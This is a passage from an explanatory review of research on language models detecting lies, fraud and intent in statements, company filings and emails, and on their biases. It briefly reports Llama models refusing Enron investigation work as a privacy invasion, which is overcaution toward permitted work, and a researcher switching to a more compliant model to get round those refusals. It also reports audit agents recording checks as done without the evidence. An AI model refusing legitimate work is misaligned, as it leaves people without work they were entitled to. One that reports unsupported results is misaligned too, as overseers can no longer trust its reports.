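The last column gives truths and lies equal weight, which matters because the dataset contains more truths than lies. By Markowitz and Levine's counts, 416 of the 700 statements were truthful, so a program that always answered "true" would have been right 59.4% of the time, more often than any of the theories. Truth-default theory's 57.9% accuracy came from classifying nearly every statement as truthful.

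The effect was strongest in the cheating interviews. In one set, about 84% of the students were honest. The models classified 85% of these honest students as honest when given only the short description of truth-default theory, and 25% when given the description of leakage theory. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gave the models a rule for answering when they had no information about the statements, but didn't add any information.

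Two of the theories seem to have helped a little. Both focus on the content of a statement, such as its detail, which a text preserves, whereas leakage theory relies partly on facial expressions. But with the description of "details and complications", the models correctly judged 70.6% of the hotel reviews and only 51.7% of the descriptions of friends. Travellers who have stayed at a hotel may well give more detail than paid writers who haven't, so the gap could reflect the same problem with sources that Soldner and colleagues found.

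An investigator who writes "fraudsters tend to be vague" into a prompt is supplying such a theory. With different theories in their prompts, two agencies could give the same model the same claimants' statements and accuse very different numbers of people, without either agency being better at finding the liars.

### Whether the text contains a signal

Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, suspected that most successes in this field come from how researchers collect their data. They built datasets in which a statement counts as deceptive if it contradicts what its writer believes, whether or not it is true. In the improved version, each participant chose the statement they believed most strongly from a list of ten, on subjects such as whether camels store fat or water in their humps, then confirmed the choice and gave their reasons. Participants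 then wrote one argument for the statement and one for its opposite, expecting a bonus for being convincing and believing that the public would see the results.

Every participant wrote both an honest and a deceptive argument, so differences between writers couldn't reveal which arguments were deceptive. The researchers checked the verbal cues that psychologists associate with lying, such as fewer first-person pronouns and vaguer descriptions. None had a statistically significant correlation with deception in German or English. In four other English datasets, some correlations were significant, but they were weak and inconsistent. For example, language that a standard word-counting program rates as "authentic" was a sign of honesty in essays about opinions but of deception in descriptions of people's plans.

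A small language model trained on one of the older opinion datasets scored nearly 0.8 on that dataset, where random guessing scores about 0.5. On the new datasets, every type of model scored close to random guessing. Large language models given a simple prompt labeled most of the arguments honest. When prompted to reason step by step, smaller models labeled most arguments deceptive, while larger ones, including GPT-4o, still labeled most of them honest. In their explanations of wrong answers, the models often treated factual accuracy or the expression of a personal opinion as evidence of honesty.

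These results show that no verbal sign of lying appears wherever people write things they don't believe, though some lies may still leave traces. The participants were arguing a case, as the assigned essayists did in the Castro experiment, and had little to lose. They also weren't describing their own experiences, so a lack of sensory or checkable detail wouldn't have indicated lying. Soldner and colleagues' classifiers reached 60–70% accuracy when phone reviews differed only in honesty, probably because a phone's owner has real experiences to report and has to depart from them to lie. An officer who invents a meeting with a rival bidder may leave similar traces, but a false statement of opinion, such as "I believe this firm offers the best value", may not.

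### The dispute over a ceiling

Loconte and colleagues suggest that detecting lies from words has an accuracy ceiling of 70–75%. Their main argument is that very different methods reach similar accuracy. Trained people who score statements by hand for signs of real memory reach about 70%. Interviewers who make lying more mentally demanding reach about 71%. Computer programs reach 74.4%, and neither larger models nor better ways of representing text have raised this much. If all these methods rely on the same limited signal, their accuracy should level off at about the same point.

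The other explanation, which Loconte and colleagues also support, is that poor data hold the scores down. When some labels are wrong, even a correct answer can count as a mistake. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong at random and a detector's real accuracy is *a*, its measured accuracy is:

measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a measured accuracy of 74.4% corresponds to a real accuracy of about 80.5%. A perfect detector would score only 75% if a quarter of the labels were wrong. An error rate that high is conceivable when the labels come from verdicts or human impressions, but less plausible when volunteers received clear instructions. Even then, some volunteers may invent details in honest accounts or base their lies on real memories.

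But poor data can also raise scores, as the smartphone experiment shows. Some results in the meta-analysis also suggest this. Predicted accuracy is lower for data with verifiable ground truth than for unchecked instructions, and only 62% for offline experiments. Cleaner data might therefore give a lower average than 74.4%. The average also isn't a limit on how accurate a model can be. RoBERTa reached 88% on the hotel reviews in Miah and colleagues' tests, and that score is doubtful because of where the reviews came from, not because it exceeds 75%.

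The evidence for a fixed ceiling is therefore weak, because the agreement at 70–75% could result from errors that push in opposite directions. The problems with the data do more to explain why nobody knows the true figure than to show that better data would raise it. The limit seems more likely to vary with the type of lie and with what the reader can compare it to. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may find subtler patterns but can't recover information the writer left out.

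Some of the missing information may be elsewhere in the file. According to Markowitz and Levine, truth-default theory holds that the best ways to detect lies are evidence and confessions, and tests on isolated statements provide neither. The purchasing officer's claim to have no connection with any bidder may sound sincere, but a civil registry would show it to be false, and an old email about the cousin's firm could show that the officer knew. The 74.4% figure doesn't measure this kind of comparison between documents, so it doesn't limit how well a model could do at it.

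Comparing documents also requires the model to judge individual claims, because lies often appear in accounts that are mostly true. *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) presents a dataset of 2,084 autobiographical statements, with annotations that show where the lies are in the deceptive ones and how central those lies are to the story. Researchers could use it to test whether a model can find the false part of a statement. Finding the false part of the officer's memo would be far more useful than judging the memo as a whole, since nine out of ten sentences may be true.

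### True statements with bad motives

Velutharambath and colleagues point out that someone can deceive with a true statement. Their example is a person who doesn't believe that the Earth revolves around the Sun but writes that it does, to appear informed. A fact-checker would find the statement true, but by the researchers' definition the writer is being deceptive.

Even a detector that could read beliefs would miss a more ordinary kind of deception, misleading people with true statements. Suppose the officer's memo says, "This firm has cleaned the town library for three years without a complaint." This is true and the officer believes it, but the officer may have included it so that nobody asks who owns the firm. Companies can mislead investors in the same way. Information manipulation theory, one of the seven theories that Markowitz and Levine tested, predicts that omission is the most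 common form of deception. Yet 64% of the reports in Loconte and colleagues' review dealt with fabrication.

Detecting a lie doesn't establish the motive behind it. One officer who falsely denies being related to a bidder may be hiding a bribe. Another may have chosen the firm for its work, realised too late that they should have declared the kinship, and lied for fear of losing their job. A perfect lie detector would flag both denials, but an investigator couldn't tell from the results which officer was corrupt.

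## Fraud and misconduct in real company records

Company records avoid two weaknesses of most lie-detection experiments, because the people who wrote them had money, jobs and sometimes their freedom at stake, and a reader can compare one document with another. Regulators or the companies themselves also sometimes establish later that a report was fraudulent, so researchers can check some of a model's judgments. Researchers have tested language models on annual reports and workplace emails, but several of these tests measure something other than the ability to judge intent.

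### Japanese annual reports

In *EDINET-Bench*, Sugiura, Ishida and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can detect accounting fraud in Japanese companies' annual reports. They collected about 41,700 reports from EDINET, the Japanese government's website for company filings. When a company corrects an old report, it files an amended version that states the reason, which can be anything from a wrong share count to accounting fraud.

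The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read 6,712 amended reports and decide whether the stated reason for each amendment indicated fraud. It labelled 668 of them fraudulent. The researchers read all 668 and found that fewer than 5% gave a reason that seemed unrelated to fraud, such as a change of board members. For comparison, they picked 700 companies at random and took one report from each, leaving out any already identified as fraudulent. File-conversion errors removed some reports from both groups. The test set had 224 reports, 122 of them fraudulent, and another 865 were available for training. No company appeared in both the test and training sets.

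Claude could read the company's own explanation of what had gone wrong, which makes using a model to write the answer key less circular. But the researchers describe checking only the reports that Claude labelled fraudulent, so the number of frauds it missed among the other 6,044 is unknown. Companies would also rather admit to an error than to a fraud, and a company that disguised its reason could end up in the honest group.

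The models gave each report a probability of fraud. They saw either a summary of key figures, the summary with full financial tables, or all of this with the written sections. These are some of the ROC-AUC scores:

| Model | Summary | With tables | With tables and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
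| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Random forest | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

A random forest, a conventional program that combines the votes of many decision trees, matched or beat every language model. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the random forest had been trained on the 865 labelled reports, while the language models in the table were given no examples. The language models were also told that an accountant had verified the report and that its numbers were consistent. They were asked to concentrate on non-numerical red flags, whereas the random forest got its best scores from numbers alone.

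The gaps are also small for a test of this size. With 224 reports, a score of 0.73 has a margin of error of about ±0.065, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the random forest are effectively tied.

GPT-5's yes-or-no verdicts were worse than its ranking. Sugiura and colleagues also report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 when verdicts have no relation to the truth and 1 when they are perfect. GPT-5 scored 0.07 with the text and exactly 0 with the summary, the score it would get by giving every report the same verdict. An investigator could get some use from GPT-5's ranking of the companies, but almost none from its verdict on a particular company.

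### Company size and famous auditors

A program can rank companies fairly well without detecting any deception. Sugiura and colleagues found that total assets and comprehensive income were among the most important figures in the logistic regression, which tended to classify large companies as honest and small ones as fraudulent. Small companies may commit more fraud, but a company's size doesn't show what its managers intended.

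Some language models seem to have relied on reputation in a similar way. One model, explaining its answer, cited an audit by Azusa, a reputable firm, as a point in the company's favour. An auditor's name can be evidence, since a careful firm may deter fraud or turn away suspicious clients. But the fraudulent reports had also passed an audit, and a model that trusts famous auditors will be easiest to fool in the largest scandals. Most models scored higher with the written sections, but these contain clues such as the auditor's name, so the improvement doesn't show that the models noticed deceptive wording.

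All of these models are old by late 2026, and newer results on this test are scarce. *Staged Continual Adaptation of Multimodal Foundation Models for Japanese Financial Documents* (2026) describes a model trained specifically on such documents. Its best run scored 0.614 using the summary and tables, close to GPT-5's 0.62, but the average over three training runs was only 0.547. A single good run can therefore easily mislead on a test like this. These results tell us little about the strongest models now available.

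### American enforcement cases

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *AuditFraudBench*, used newer models and American cases. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, publishes releases describing the accounting misconduct it has acted against. The researchers matched releases about 84 companies with the companies' original filings and, where they could, with the corrected versions. A DeepSeek model helped to select the cases and extract the details, and people made spot checks. The benchmark has three tasks:

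| Task | What the model sees | Number of items | GPT-5.5 | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does management's explanation account for the change in the figures? | Original figures, corrected figures and the explanation | 34 | 100% | 100% |
| Is this passage misleading? | The passage alone | 294 | 4% | 25% |
| Which of five types of fraud is this? | A description of the misconduct | 295 | 52% | 52% |

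Because every case comes from an enforcement action, the correct answer is always "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. A program that flagged every case as misconduct would get full marks on both. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the cases are all positive and advise caution about the high scores on the first task.

Those perfect scores mean even less than this suggests. The prompt asks whether management's explanation accounts for the difference between the original and corrected figures. But management wrote the explanation before anyone corrected the figures, so even an honest executive could not have explained the correction. In one case, MQ Associates first reported a 2002 profit of $1.2 million and later corrected it to a loss of $3.7 million, because it had underestimated how much of the money owed to it would never be paid. The models were given an explanation about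 growth in the number of the company's centres between 1997 and 2000. GPT-5.5 rejected it for covering the wrong years, which is true but requires no understanding of the fraud.

In the third task, someone else has already detected the fraud, and the model only has to classify it. GPT-5.5 was right 52% of the time, a modest improvement on the 37% it would have scored by always answering "revenue timing", the most common type. Some of its errors are debatable. For example, two newspapers owned by the Tribune Company inflated their circulation figures, partly through "fictitious sales". GPT-5.5 chose revenue timing, whose definition in the prompt includes fictitious sales. The expected answer was "narrative distortion", because circulation isn't a line in the accounts.

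### Whether a lone passage can support the verdict

GPT-5.5 recognised only 12 of 294 misleading passages (4%), which looks like extreme gullibility. The best model, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Qwen family, recognised 72.

Liu and colleagues blame "omission blindness", arguing that the models look for false statements but not for what a passage leaves out. One passage from Tribune's 2002 report attributes a 2% rise in revenue to improvements in publishing, broadcasting and other divisions. DeepSeek-V4-flash judged it factual and not misleading, but the answer key labels it misleading because it doesn't mention the circulation fraud.

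Nothing in the passage indicates that there was a fraud. Honest media companies write the same kind of sentence in a good year, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Fraud is uncommon in company filings, so "not misleading" is the sensible answer for most of these passages taken alone. In the Tellabs case, Judge Posner had far more evidence than a press release.

A careful auditor would say that the passage doesn't contain enough information and ask for the circulation records, but the prompt required the model to answer true or false. GPT-4 also lost marks for being cautious about what Lisa knew in the faux pas story, although that story at least contained a clue.

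Some of the correct answers aren't reassuring either. A passage from Premier Financial Bancorp gives the bank's total assets as $62 million and its loans as $332 million. Both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash called the passage misleading because a bank's loans are part of its assets and can't exceed them. Neither model mentioned the actual fraud, which involved fictitious loans and hidden losses. The impossible total could easily be a typing or copying mistake, and a model that treats such mistakes as deception would accuse careless companies as well as dishonest ones.

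The benchmark can't show how often that would happen because it contains no honest passages. Qwen's 25% could reflect better judgment than GPT-5.5's 4%, or just a greater tendency to call any passage misleading. If Qwen also called 25% of honest passages misleading, its answers would not help tell the two kinds apart. The test would be far more informative if it paired each passage with a similar one from a company that nobody has accused, and gave the model access to the rest of both filings.

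Some researchers give their programs more to compare. *Financial statement fraud detection via large language models* looks for changes in the management discussion from year to year, which helps to separate a company's usual style from a sudden change. *Unearthing Financial Statement Fraud* (2026) uses news coverage and information about similar companies, and reports a sensitivity of 98.2% on frauds announced by regulators. Sensitivity alone can't establish how well the method works, because it doesn't measure how often honest companies are flagged. The study argues that sensitivity contributes more than precision to the method's economic value. That may be true for an investor who can avoid a suspicious company's shares, but a false accusation can harm the company.

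Executives can also say unusual things for innocent reasons, such as a merger or a factory fire. In research described by Fortune (2024), GPT-4 Turbo read transcripts of calls between executives and investors and labeled comments "usual" or "unusual". The article presents this as a way to notice when executives aren't being forthcoming. An "unusual" label can direct an analyst to a passage, but it doesn't show that anyone is hiding something.

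### Agents that carry out audits

Newer models can search a whole set of company records, so they don't have to judge a single passage in isolation. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 of them as audit agents on invented records for six companies, with an average of 179 files per company. Auditors spent over 1,100 hours developing and reviewing the tests. In each of the 45 main tasks, an agent had to complete a workpaper, a spreadsheet in which auditors record their checks and conclusions.

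Claude Opus 5.5 did best, meeting every criterion on 69% of attempts. On 44% of tasks, it did so in all eight attempts. GPT-6 Astra met every criterion on 44% of attempts. Every model satisfied more than 85% of the individual criteria, so a typical failed workpaper was mostly correct but contained an error. The agents took minutes to do work that would take an auditor an estimated two to twelve hours.

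These scores measure whether agents follow audit procedures, not whether they can detect fraud. The researchers designed the records to contain few of the errors and ambiguities found in real ones. Two of the recurring mistakes are still relevant to judging motives. Agents sometimes confirmed that customers had paid by checking a list prepared by the company instead of a bank statement. This is a failure of motivational vigilance, since a company that invents sales can also invent the list. Agents also tended to fill in the workpaper from whatever they had instead of leaving an item open when the necessary evidence was missing. In the purchasing case, an agent with this habit might fail to find a declaration and record that the officer declared no conflict of interest, even though nobody had given it the folder of declarations.

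Other audit tests also don't measure whether a model can infer intent. *Herculean* (2026) includes 67 tasks in which an agent checks whether a figure in a real American filing agrees with the figures it depends on. *AuditCopilot* (2025) uses language models to find suspicious entries in a company's ledger. An agent that did these tasks perfectly would find more discrepancies, but someone would still have to decide which were mistakes and which were deliberate. This matters most for agents that can report misconduct on their own, because a report may go out before anyone looks for an innocent explanation.

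### Finding relevant emails

Most research on workplace messages uses the archive of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after widespread accounting fraud. *A Sensitivity-Aware Test Collection for Search Among Personal Information* (2026) recounts that investigators released about 1.5 million emails, and that researchers later published a cleaned version with about 500,000, from which they have removed some messages at employees' request. The archive contains office language from situations with real stakes, but almost no ground truth about intent. One widely used set of human labels sorts 1,702 emails, about 0.3% of the cleaned version, into 53 categories. The court cases established that certain executives committed fraud, but did not establish what each employee meant by each email.

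Researchers have therefore mostly tested whether models can find things in the archive. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, studied how criminals might misuse this ability. Models found passwords and other private data more completely and accurately than conventional software did. They also identified more personal matters, such as an executive's affair with a colleague. Looking at an email is enough to check whether it contains a password, but not whether its author was trying to hide a loss.

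In *Scout*, Murtuza (2025) used language models to help investigators decide which files to read first. The program summarised Enron emails and pointed out details such as meetings and purchases. Llama models often refused the work as an invasion of privacy, so Murtuza switched to a more compliant model, Hermes 3. The paper gives no accuracy figures, on the grounds that the models' output varies from run to run, but that is a reason to run the test many times and report the spread. Murtuza warns that the program may miss important files and that investigators must still examine everything it doesn't flag.

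Murtuza's prompt also included background on the Enron investigation, which helps a model recognise relevant messages but carries the same risk of bias as the interviews about cheating.

The most impressive figures come from the company that sells Aid4Mail, an email-analysis program. *Beyond Keywords*, a Forensic Focus article promoting the program, describes a test of 18 models on 35,267 emails. The categories included bribery and illicit financial activity. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest overall score, 97.9%, and a smaller model that runs on an investigator's own computer scored 93.1%. In a separate test of whether models could identify relevant emails, the best models found 96–100% of them with a precision of 91–98%.

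These are a vendor's claims about its own product. Of the 35,267 emails, only 1,170 were used in the three tests with known answers. The other 34,097 came from an archive that the company used to measure speed and cost. Half of the emails in the relevance test were relevant, but the article acknowledges that the share in real investigations is often below 10%, which would lower precision.

Even if the figures are accurate, they don't show that a model can judge intent. The article opens with an example much like the purchasing officer's, in which a finance director is suspected of sending payments to companies owned by a relative. It says the software "infers intent from phrasing", but the reported scores are for assigning emails to categories. In a search for relevant messages, the "bribery" category could properly include emails in which a lawyer warns staff about bribery, an employee refuses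 a bribe or an employee arranges one, though only the last is evidence of guilt.

The article also argues that classification is safer than free writing because a model that only chooses a label can't invent a date or a name. That is correct, but labelling a named person's email "bribery" is also a factual claim that can be false. The software's option to label an email "inconclusive" is a better safeguard.

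A model can still help with a first search without being right about intent, because keyword searches miss a great deal. The article cites a 1985 study in which experienced legal professionals believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents when they had found 20%. A model that found most of the emails about the cousin's firm would help the auditor even if it could not interpret "keep this simple".

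### Emails that differ in more than intent

Some researchers do try to classify emails by what the sender wanted. *Social Engineering Attack Detection in Corporate Communications* (2026) describes a classifier that uses words suggesting intentions and emotions to detect messages that try to manipulate employees, for example into revealing a password. Its 82,078 emails came from several existing collections. Technical discussion was one of the strongest signs that an email was legitimate, because almost all the technical emails were in the legitimate collections, a problem the hotel reviews also had. The researchers removed this and two other categories of words, since an attacker can easily write about technical subjects too.

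Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026) came closer to inferring motives in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework*. An *insider threat* is someone who misuses legitimate access to an organisation's systems, such as an employee who copies confidential files for a competitor. The paper's detector combines records of logins, file use and emails with a program that infers each person's goals from their actions. The program is a conventional theory-of-mind system, not a language model.

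They tested four versions in a simulated company with 42 people, eight of them malicious. The averages over ten runs were:

| Version | Malicious insiders found | Precision (people flagged) | False alarms per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and unusual activity | 95% | 41% | 33.7 |
| With inferred goals and email analysis | 100% | 63% | 49.3 |
| With several kinds of evidence required | 84% | 97% | 0.2 |
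| With an email classifier trained on Enron data | 90% | 100% | 0.0 |

Adding inferred goals and email analysis raised the number of false alarms, but the precision figures imply that the number of innocent people flagged per run dropped from about eleven to about five. The researchers added both features at once, so the table can't show how much the inferred goals contributed.

Requiring at least two different kinds of evidence made the larger difference. Under this rule, an inferred bad intention can't confirm an alarm by itself. The program also multiplies its intent score by 0.85 for every approved event that offers an innocent explanation, so three approvals reduce it by 39%. This is a crude version of what the Supreme Court asked judges to do in the Tellabs case. The drawback is that the average time from the first malicious act to a confirmed alarm rose from 16 simulation steps to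 53, and to 83 with the Enron classifier.

The detector raised almost no false alarms in the simulation, but that probably wouldn't hold in a real company. The simulated agents have explicit beliefs, goals and plans, which generate the intent signals the detector uses. Real employees don't give their employer such signals. The "Enron classifier" had also learned to distinguish spam from ordinary mail, which is a different task from recognising a dishonest colleague, and its ROC-AUC was only 0.65 even on the spam task. It failed to transfer to invented emails about running buildings and equipment until Kausar and colleagues trained it on examples of them.

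### Fraud that nobody caught

Almost all of this research on real companies counts a company as honest unless someone has proved otherwise. Suppose 40 companies in 1,000 commit fraud and regulators catch 10 of them. A perfect detector would flag all 40, but a researcher using the regulators' list would count 30 of these as false alarms and report a precision of 25%. A detector that had learned only what attracts regulators' attention would flag the 10 known cases and get a perfect score.

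ROC-AUC suffers less from a few hidden frauds. If a share *u* of the supposedly honest reports are fraudulent, and these look just like the known frauds, the measured score is:

measured ROC-AUC = (1 − u) × true ROC-AUC + u × 0.5

With 5% hidden fraud, a true score of 0.75 falls to about 0.74, a drop much too small to explain the weak results on the Japanese reports.

But hidden frauds probably differ from the known ones, since they are likely to be better concealed or to come from companies that regulators watch less closely. For example, the logistic regression rates small companies as more likely to be fraudulent. Perhaps small companies commit more fraud, or perhaps they are worse at hiding it, and a dataset of caught frauds can't distinguish between these explanations. AuditFraudBench narrows the selection further by keeping only cases with a clearly described method and a traceable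 effect on the accounts. A model could do well on such cases and still miss the frauds that most need finding.

The source of the labels also affects how well they separate fraud from error. *Financial misstatement detection* (2023) compared classifiers trained on SEC enforcement releases, which cover intentional misstatements, with classifiers trained on a broader list that may include honest mistakes. Classifiers that used the text of the filings did better on the enforcement cases. The researchers conclude that intentional misstatements are easier to distinguish from ordinary reports, but the SEC may pursue the most blatant cases, which could also explain the result. To test the ability that matters to an auditor, researchers would have to check whether a classifier can tell intentional misstatements from honest ones of similar size.

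Random audits would give better labels, because investigators would examine companies that nobody suspected. But they are expensive, and even a thorough audit can miss a fraud. A cheaper improvement is to wait longer before labeling a report honest. Sugiura and colleagues stopped collecting data in April 2025, so a company that filed its report in 2024 had at most 16 months to correct it. If a fraud in that report took three years to emerge, the report would have been labeled honest.

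### Cases that the model already knows

Fraud in old cases has had time to come to light, but a language model's training data may include the outcomes. This can inflate the model's score, an effect called *look-ahead bias*. A model may flag an Enron executive's emails as suspicious because its training data included the verdict, even if the emails contain no clues. The auditor's file on the purchasing officer has no well-known outcome for the model to draw on.

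*MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) describes how this problem has affected research on predicting share prices. It cites an evaluation in which much of the apparent profit from language models' predictions disappeared after researchers controlled for look-ahead bias and for testing only on companies that survived.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, developed a test for it. They give the model a company's name and a date, with no news or figures, and ask whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model can answer "up", "down" or "unknown". The sum of the probabilities it assigns to "up" and "down" measures how much it seems to remember:

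recall = P(up) + P(down)

In July 2020, Kodak announced a large government loan to make ingredients for drugs, and its share price rose by as much as 318% the next day. Llama 3.3 70B assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999 when given only the company's name, its stock symbol and the date. Across all companies, average recall was well above zero for dates covered by the model's training data and fell almost to zero right after that data ended in December 2023.

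A model can remember an outcome without using the memory, so the researchers then check whether its forecasts are better where recall is higher. They fit an equation of this form:

outcome = a + b × forecast + c × recall + d × (forecast × recall)

A positive *d* means forecasts predict outcomes better when the model remembers more, which is a sign of look-ahead bias. For forecasts based on news headlines, *d* was positive and highly significant. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall strengthened the link between forecast and share price by about 32%. For forecasts of companies' investment based on calls with investors, the figure was about 12%. Neither effect was significant for dates after the training data ended.

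The test would need to be adapted carefully for fraud. Share prices rise about as often as they fall, so a model's confident "up" probably reflects memorized information. But most companies never face a fraud case, so a model could confidently answer "no" when asked whether a company committed fraud without having memorized anything. A confident "yes" from the name and year alone would be a more useful warning of memorization.

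Sugiura and colleagues ran two simpler checks on the Japanese reports. They asked seven models to name the company from its financial tables, and none succeeded more than 5% of the time. They also compared fraud-detection scores across years. If the models had been remembering older cases, scores should have dropped for recent years, but they didn't. Both results are reassuring, but the naming test left out the written sections, which describe the company's history and may identify it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest with those sections included. The researchers accept that they can't entirely rule out that the models remembered some cases.

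AuditFraudBench offers indirect evidence that models don't always use relevant information from their training. Many of its cases are around 20 years old, and GPT-5.5's training data probably covered some of them. If the model had recognised the companies and used that information, it would have labelled far more than 4% of the passages misleading.

Researchers can also try to remove the memory. Deleting names and dates helps, but according to Gao and colleagues it leaves subtler cues, and simply telling a model to ignore later events doesn't reliably work. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, adjust the model's output as it writes. They train one small model on the knowledge to forget and another on the knowledge to keep, then change the large model's score for each possible next word:

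adjusted score = large model's score + α × (keep model's score − forget model's score)

Words to which only the "forget" model gives a high probability become less likely in the large model's answer. The constant α sets the strength of the correction. In their tests, this greatly reduced a model's recall of memorised company takeovers, with little effect on its general abilities. They didn't test it on fraud. For that, a researcher would also have to make the model forget the newspaper articles, court rulings and later commentary about each case without removing its general knowledge of how frauds work.

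The cleanest way to avoid look-ahead bias is to test a model on reports published after its training ended. But frauds in these reports have had the least time to emerge, so the labels are less reliable. A researcher can avoid both problems by having a model score this year's filings now, storing the scores and comparing them with the corrections and enforcement actions of the next five or ten years. The results would be far more trustworthy than any of the scores above, but the model would no longer be in use by the time they were available.

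## Experiments that change one detail of the same case

Researchers can find some of a model's errors without waiting years for ground truth. They give the model two versions of the same record, changing one feature that should not matter, and check whether the inferred motive changes.

Suppose a researcher has 200 purchasing files, each containing an email like "keep this simple", and makes two copies of every file. The sender is called Emily in one copy and Tamika in the other. A model decides that the sender was hiding something in 84 of the Emily copies (42%) and 96 of the Tamika copies (48%). The researcher doesn't know who was really hiding something, but the name doesn't change the answer. Whenever the two copies of a file get different verdicts, one verdict must be wrong. That happened in at least 12 files, so at least 12 of the 400 verdicts (3%) are wrong. In general, if the model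 gives a verdict for a share *a* of one version and a share *b* of the other:

average error rate ≥ |a − b| / 2

The true error rate could be much higher, because the model may have been harsher on Tamika in 30 files and on Emily in 18. That would produce the same difference of 12 but 48 wrong verdicts. Some of these would be random, since models can answer the same prompt differently. Running the Emily copies twice would show how many are random.

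### Names and dialects

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, ran tests of this kind on 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. In the first experiment, the models answered yes-or-no questions about people from short self-introductions that differed only in the name. In the second, they read 35 texts written both in standard American English and in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own consistent grammar. These are the average changes in the share of "yes" answers, in percentage points:

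| Judgment | Black name instead of White name | AAVE instead of standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Hireable | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Self-disciplined | −6.0 | −14.8 |
| Educated speaker | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Professional tone | −0.9 | −77.4 |

The names had little effect on judgments of hostility. Eighteen of the 19 models rated people with Black names as aggressive more often, but the difference averaged 1.2 points and was statistically significant in only one model. The models were slightly less likely to judge people with Arab names as angry.

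Dialect had a much larger effect. Twenty of the texts were short messages expressing frustration or confrontation, and the models were 15 points more likely to call these messages angry when they were in AAVE. The models were also 14 points less likely to find an introduction credible when it was in AAVE, the result most relevant to inferring dishonesty.

Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models not to mark down job applicants with minority names, the best-known form of discrimination, and have overcorrected. A council that tested a model by swapping names on emails might therefore find almost no bias, even if the model misjudged staff who write in a different dialect.

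Hofmann and colleagues had found a similar split in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). They adapted the *matched guise* method from sociolinguistics, in which listeners hear recordings in different dialects and describe the speakers. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), models expressed fairly positive stereotypes when a prompt mentioned African Americans explicitly, but judged writers negatively when only the dialect implied their race. The gap was especially large in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Törnberg's results suggest that the problem persisted in later models, though not necessarily in the strongest ones of late 2026.

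The size of Törnberg's dialect effects may depend partly on how he produced the AAVE versions. He applied a list of grammatical features to standard English, and the result may not read like anyone's natural writing. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), which extends matched guise to Nigerian varieties of English, acknowledges a related problem with its Nigerian versions, which a language model wrote.

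Törnberg also showed the models ten texts at a time, usually in a mixture of dialects. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that models show more bias when they compare dialects directly. A benefit agency that put several claimants' statements into one prompt could set up the same kind of comparison.

### Jokes with the speaker and listener exchanged

Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, tested judgments of malice directly. They told five models that one person had made a joke to another and asked whether the speaker's intent was benign, malicious or uncertain. Then they exchanged the two people's identities. The share of jokes that the models judged malicious changed considerably:

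| Speaker and listener | Type of joke | Malicious | Malicious when exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able-bodied to disabled | No mention of identity | 46.2% | 21.4% |
| Wealthy to poor | No mention of identity | 51.5% | 31.2% |
| White to Black | About Chinese people | 73.1% | 44.3% |

The models rarely chose "uncertain", although a joke without context is a good reason to choose it. If the percentages in the last row were probabilities for a single case, swapping the two people would count as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3.4.

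These are some of the largest differences in the study. Across all pairs of identities, the average difference was equivalent to roughly 4 to 10 percentage points for jokes that mentioned no identity, depending on the model, and 15 to 19 points for jokes about a third group.

The models were more suspicious of speakers from groups with more social power, but in Törnberg's dialect experiment they were harsher on a disadvantaged group. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the cue and the question, so an agency can't correct it by making a model more lenient toward minorities.

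Kim and colleagues accept that models may treat some pairs differently, because the same words can mean different things depending on who says them to whom. But they argue that the speaker's and listener's identities shouldn't matter when the joke is about neither of them. They seem right to object to confident verdicts in that case, though a model could reasonably use the identities to form a weak suspicion.

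The experiment also changes the speaker and the listener at once, so the models may have been reacting to the listener. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that models rated a person's moral character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale when that person was the victim of a minor harm. A model that treats a disabled listener as a victim might judge any speaker harshly. Researchers could test this by changing only the speaker.

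### Explanations of success and failure

Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, tested how models explain what happens to people. Their 140,000 prompts describe someone succeeding or failing in one of ten settings, such as school, work or the law, and vary the person's gender, race, religion and nationality. The model chooses between effort, ability, the difficulty of the task and luck. The researchers then calculate how much it favours personal causes over circumstances:

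d = (P(effort) + P(ability)) − (P(difficulty) + P(luck))

If a model attributes a failed exam to low effort with 40% probability, low ability with 20%, a difficult exam with 30% and bad luck with 10%, *d* is 0.2. This means the model leans slightly toward blaming the student.

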